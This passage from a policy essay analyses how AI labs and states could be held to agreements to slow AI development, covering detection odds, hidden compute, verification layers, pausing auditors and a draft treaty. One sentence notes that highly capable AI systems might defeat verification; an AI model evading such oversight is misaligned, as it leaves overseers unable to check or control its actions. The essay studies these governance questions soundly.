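Suppose all three labs have joined in the free-rider version, and one considers cheating in secret. It would get 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. Let d be the chance of detection and L the penalty. Cheating is then worth 5 − dL on average, so complying is better if

d > 2/L.

| Penalty for a cheat | Detection must be more likely than |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | 80% |
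| 4 | 50% |
| 8 | 25% |
| 20 | 10% |

Inspectors therefore don't have to catch every secret training run. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of agreements to restrain AI development, reaches the same conclusion for countries. In one of its examples, a roughly 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating no better than cooperating.

In the model, a country that cheated despite just enough monitoring to deter it would still succeed about 68% of the time. The chance of catching it is 1 − e^(−mw), where m is the intensity of monitoring and w is the length of the detection window. Cutting the chance of success to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring. Each country also pays for monitoring, so a more effective system can be too expensive to attract voluntary members.

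Heavier penalties also punish compliant labs after false alarms, which limits how well they can substitute for better monitoring. If inspectors wrongly accuse a compliant lab with probability f, complying is worth 3 − fL, and the condition becomes (d − f)L > 2. With a penalty of 4 and a 10% chance of a false accusation, detection has to be more than 60% likely instead of 50%. With a penalty of 30 and the same 10% chance, a compliant lab would expect to lose 3 to false accusations, its entire gain from the scheme.

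The chance of detecting hidden AI training depends heavily on the size of the facility. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares sites by how many Nvidia H100 chips would match their computing power. A site equivalent to 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is recognisable in satellite images. In one test, an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

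If a state actively hides its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. Much of the rest is probably traceable, but that could leave about a million unaccounted for. The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Monitoring declared data centres and tracking new chips are easier than finding hidden sites, partly because few companies can make the most advanced chips.

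Unusual hiding places may be less of a worry. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could perhaps completely hide a running underwater data center. But satellites watching fabrication yards and cable-laying ships would probably detect its construction or maintenance, and large training runs need a lot of maintenance.

A combination of weak methods can also work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification. Three use technology (security features in chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use). The others rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

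If each layer had a 20% chance of catching a cheat, all six together would have a 74% chance. But if a country hid its chips before anyone could fit the devices, leaving only the three layers that rely on people, the chance would be 49%, just too low for a penalty of 4. The methods that rely on people are also the closest to ready, since Baker and colleagues think cheats could get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that it may be very difficult to build verification that highly capable AI systems can't defeat.

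A scheme can also reduce what a cheat gains. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement is more stable the less it improves the first defector's chance of winning the race. If verification worked almost in real time, a defector might have only hours to do something decisive. In the three-lab example, reducing the gain from 2 to 0.5 would lower the required chance of detection from 50% to 12.5%. A lab that expects cheating to win it the race is harder to deter, because its gain would be far more than 2 and it might doubt that anyone could punish it afterwards.

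### A way out for members whose partners cheat

Exit and suspension clauses limit the loss from trusting the wrong partners. In the assurance version, a lab must be more than two-thirds sure of its rivals because it could lose 4. If it could suspend its membership early enough to lose only 1, it would need to be only more than one-third sure.

But free riders can also use an easy exit. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001) that escape clauses help governments reach trade agreements and keep them, as long as using a clause also hurts the government that invokes it. OpenAI's 2025 clause on rivals with weaker safeguards is somewhat similar, because the company has to disclose when it uses the clause.

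Mistakes can also end the scheme. Suppose each of the three labs has a 10% chance every year of wrongly concluding that a rival has cheated and suspending in response, and that a single suspension ends the scheme. The scheme then has a 73% chance of surviving one year and a 39% chance of surviving three. A lab that expects another to leave also has a reason to leave first.

Requiring notice before withdrawal gives the remaining members time to prepare, but it also keeps a member in the agreement while its partners are cheating. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice and the Outer Space Treaty requires a year. A year would be at least as long as the American lead over China in AI, by Amodei's estimate.

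Limited suspension seems better for AI than a simple right to leave. If an outside judge found that C had restarted its training runs, A and B could restart the same kind of run until C stopped, while keeping their evaluators and incident reports. C would gain less from cheating, and a mistaken accusation wouldn't destroy the scheme. The judge would have to decide quickly, because A and B would be falling behind in the meantime.

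### Gestures that a cheat would avoid

A lab can also reassure its rivals by doing something that a cheat would be unwilling to do. Andrew Kydd developed this idea in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). A reassuring gesture has to involve a sacrifice large enough to deter an actor that plans to exploit others, but small enough that a trustworthy actor will still make it. Kydd's main example is the end of the Cold War, when Mikhail Gorbachev made a series of concessions, including a unilateral cut of 500,000 troops announced in December 1988.

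In the free-rider version, such a gesture may have to be large. Suppose the scheme has two stages, the first carries a share s of the payoffs, and the labs continue to the second only if everyone cooperates in the first. A free rider gets 3s + 5(1 − s) if it cooperates first and then cheats, and 5s if it cheats immediately. It will therefore reveal itself in the first stage only if s is above 5/7, or about 71%.

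By this standard, Anthropic's six-week delay is probably too short for its rivals to learn much from it, because a company that planned to cheat on a much longer slowdown could also accept a six-week delay. But a large first step is risky for a sincere lab. If 71% of the payoffs came in the first stage, an assurance lab would still need to be about 56% sure that both rivals were sincere.

Jervis pointed out that reassurance is easier when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, since a state can then protect itself without alarming its neighbours. This distinction is hard for AI labs to make, because the same chips can run safety tests or train a more powerful model. A lab could solve part of the problem by letting an outside company lock its spare chips during a slowdown. A free rider might also agree to this, because it prefers a payoff of 3 to 0, but cheating would then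 be much harder.

### What a national law can do

If a law requires all three labs to join, and the government can detect and punish violations, no lab has to worry about joining alone. The government can enforce the law with fines and doesn't need to offer the labs anything in return for joining.

Suppose C is in another country and the law covers only A and B. In the assurance version, C knows that both rivals must join, so it joins voluntarily and gets 3 instead of 1. The law has the same effect as the two indemnities but doesn't require an insurer. In the free-rider version, C stays out and gets 5, while A and B each lose 4 and can't legally leave.

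A national law could start an international scheme, but only if the rival country wants the scheme to succeed. If legislators doubt that, they can write a law that takes effect only when the other country passes a matching one. This protects their own companies but leaves each government waiting for the other to act first. Amodei's proposed delay of 60 to 90 days partly avoids this problem because it is short enough for Congress to impose without waiting for China.

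### A pause that one auditor can call

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes four versions of a scheme in which, if one lab's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, every lab pauses similar work until adequate safeguards are in place.

| Version | Who watches for violations | What a violator faces | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The public and whistleblowers | Bad publicity | Each developer |
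| Pausing agreement | The other developers | Contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | The auditor | Damages for breach of contract | The auditor |
| Required pausing | A regulator | Fines | The regulator |

Voluntary pausing is closest to what companies already do, but it gives a lab almost no guarantee that its rivals will pause too. A pausing agreement adds penalties, though a developer could pay them and keep developing. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue so that breaking the agreement becomes too expensive. They want pausing to become a legal requirement eventually, but worry that a law would take too long, that companies would lobby to weaken it, and that regulators might not enforce it.

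They find the mutual auditor particularly promising. Each developer signs a contract with the same auditor, who tests all their frontier models. If one model fails, the auditor tells the other developers, and they pause until the auditor lets them resume. Because the developers stop together, none falls behind just because it reported a problem. The auditor also applies the same tests to everyone and can use its access to the models to check, to some extent, whether the developers have paused.

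The main objection is that developers may not want to give one organisation the power to stop their work. Alaga and Schuett think companies might accept this only if they trust the auditor, the tests are objective enough, and their main competitors take part. The last condition means the scheme still needs a way to start, which a threshold contract could provide.

Letting each lab choose its own auditor would require less agreement, but the auditors might disagree about what counts as dangerous. A lab that was behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up, and a leading lab could abuse the scheme to hold its rivals back. The proposed protections are transparent testing and whistleblower programmes, which would make a false alarm harder to arrange.

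The arrangements of late 2026 look more like the version with separate auditors. METR has worked with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but they have not given it the power to stop them both.

Alaga and Schuett also considered whether a pause would let China catch up. They argued that the pause would be too short for that, that export controls limited China's access to chips, and that Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier models because they feared the Communist Party's reaction. The first two reasons still have some force for a pause of a few weeks. The third looks much weaker now, since Chan describes the leading Chinese models as nearly as powerful as the best American ones.

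### Punishing only the labs that promised

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) model a scheme that punishes a developer for unsafe work only if it has promised to be safe. Developers in a large population meet in pairs and race for a prize. They tend to copy the strategies of those who do better, so successful strategies spread.

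A safe developer moves at speed 1, and an unsafe one moves s times as fast but has a probability r of causing a disaster that wipes out its own winnings. If the prize is large enough to make everyday costs unimportant, the average payoffs per round, as a share of what a lone safe winner would get, are:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 1/2 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | s(1 − r) | s(1 − r)/2 |

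Two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones if r < 1 − 1/s. But a developer who thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe prefers to be unsafe whenever r < 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, as in most of the paper's examples, these limits on r are about 33% and 78%.

| Region | Chance of disaster | Better for the pair | What spreads without commitments or penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
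| III | Below 33% | Unsafe development | Unsafe development |
| II | 33% to 78% | Safe development | Unsafe development |
| I | Above 78% | Safe development | Safe development |

Only region II needs intervention, but regulators may not know which region they are in until the technology is in wide use. Penalties for everyone who works unsafely can suppress risk-taking in region III, where risk-taking is beneficial in the model.

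Han and colleagues therefore let each pair of developers agree beforehand to be safe. A developer that breaks this promise is slowed down, either by its partner or by an outside institution. Developers that never promised face no punishment. Safe development remains dominant in region I. In the lower part of region II, the most successful strategy is to promise safety, keep the promise if the partner also promises, punish a partner that cheats, and work unsafely with anyone that won't promise. In region III, openly unsafe developers still come to dominate.

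The winning strategy in the lower part of region II is a form of conditional participation. It succeeds because the promise is binding and every violation in the model is detected. When punishment is less effective, some developers make the promise and break it. In reality, someone would need the power to slow down a developer that cheats. Cloud companies could do this by cutting off its computing power, as Alaga and Schuett suggest, but not if the developer owns its data centres.

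A more serious objection is that a disaster in this model harms only the developer that took the risk. Unsafe development is therefore socially beneficial in the model even with a 30% chance of disaster. That may be reasonable for a product that might fail, but not for an AI system that might kill people who had no part in the race. Including harm to the public would shrink region III and weaken the case for letting labs refuse. The analysis also covers only races between two developers, though Han and colleagues say the broad conclusions would hold with more.

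### A treaty with two vetoes

If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They want a worldwide halt, possibly lasting decades, and have drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead it as the first members of an executive council, each with a veto.

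The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, somewhat less than DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Running at half their rated speed, 1,000 hidden H100s could reach the banned level in a little over three weeks, while 16 would take about four years. The low limit on chips therefore gives inspectors much more time, but they would also have to find sites far smaller than satellites can reliably detect.

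Better algorithms would make the search even harder. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability falls to a third every year. At that rate, work that takes 16 chips today would take less than one chip three years from now. The treaty therefore also restricts research, and this restriction is one of its most controversial parts.

Countries that refused to join the treaty would lose access to large quantities of AI chips and the equipment for making them, while members would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. As with a Montreal-style trade ban, these incentives would work mainly on third countries, because both the United States and China would have to enforce the restrictions.

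The guarantees between those two countries are weaker. A member can ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the host must grant access within 24 hours of the council's approval. But the council has to decide unanimously, so either founding member could block an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had broken the treaty.

The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries run their own verification programmes and giving them all the information the treaty's technical staff collect. A refusal to allow an inspection would also be informative. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation, as nuclear inspectors may do. But the other country would then have to decide alone how to respond.

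If a country ignores warnings and sanctions, the draft allows "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Members promise not to retaliate against a justified action. The threat of such actions makes L in the detection formula enormous, but only if it is credible, and neither country could safely bomb the other's data centres. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence a promising alternative to a race, but warns that it risks military escalation and is unlikely to stop AI progress permanently. Scher and colleagues would use force only as a last resort. They spell out the threat because they think clear rules would make it more effective and harder to misuse.

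Leaving the treaty would be very difficult. A member must give 12 months' notice and, under supervision, hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its chip-making equipment. This protects the members that stay, but it gives a country poor options if its partners cheat. If China discovered a secret American project, it would have to either stay in a treaty that wasn't working or give up its own chips to leave. A government that was unsure of its partners would have good reason not to join.

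The draft's commentary mentions other arrangements that might protect both sides more equally. Each country could have the power to shut down the other's chips permanently, or both could keep important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them if their owner left the treaty. Neither arrangement requires a world government, but each country would have to be sure that its rival couldn't trigger or disable it at will.

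Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for any of this, but argue that governments can begin with smaller steps and should have a detailed plan ready in case they become more worried. One possible sequence in the draft starts with joint declarations, limited disclosures about chips and research into verification. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 resembles some of these early steps. Later in the sequence, the two countries would test ways of checking how chips are used before the full treaty took effect, so each could see how well the monitoring worked before its security depended on it.
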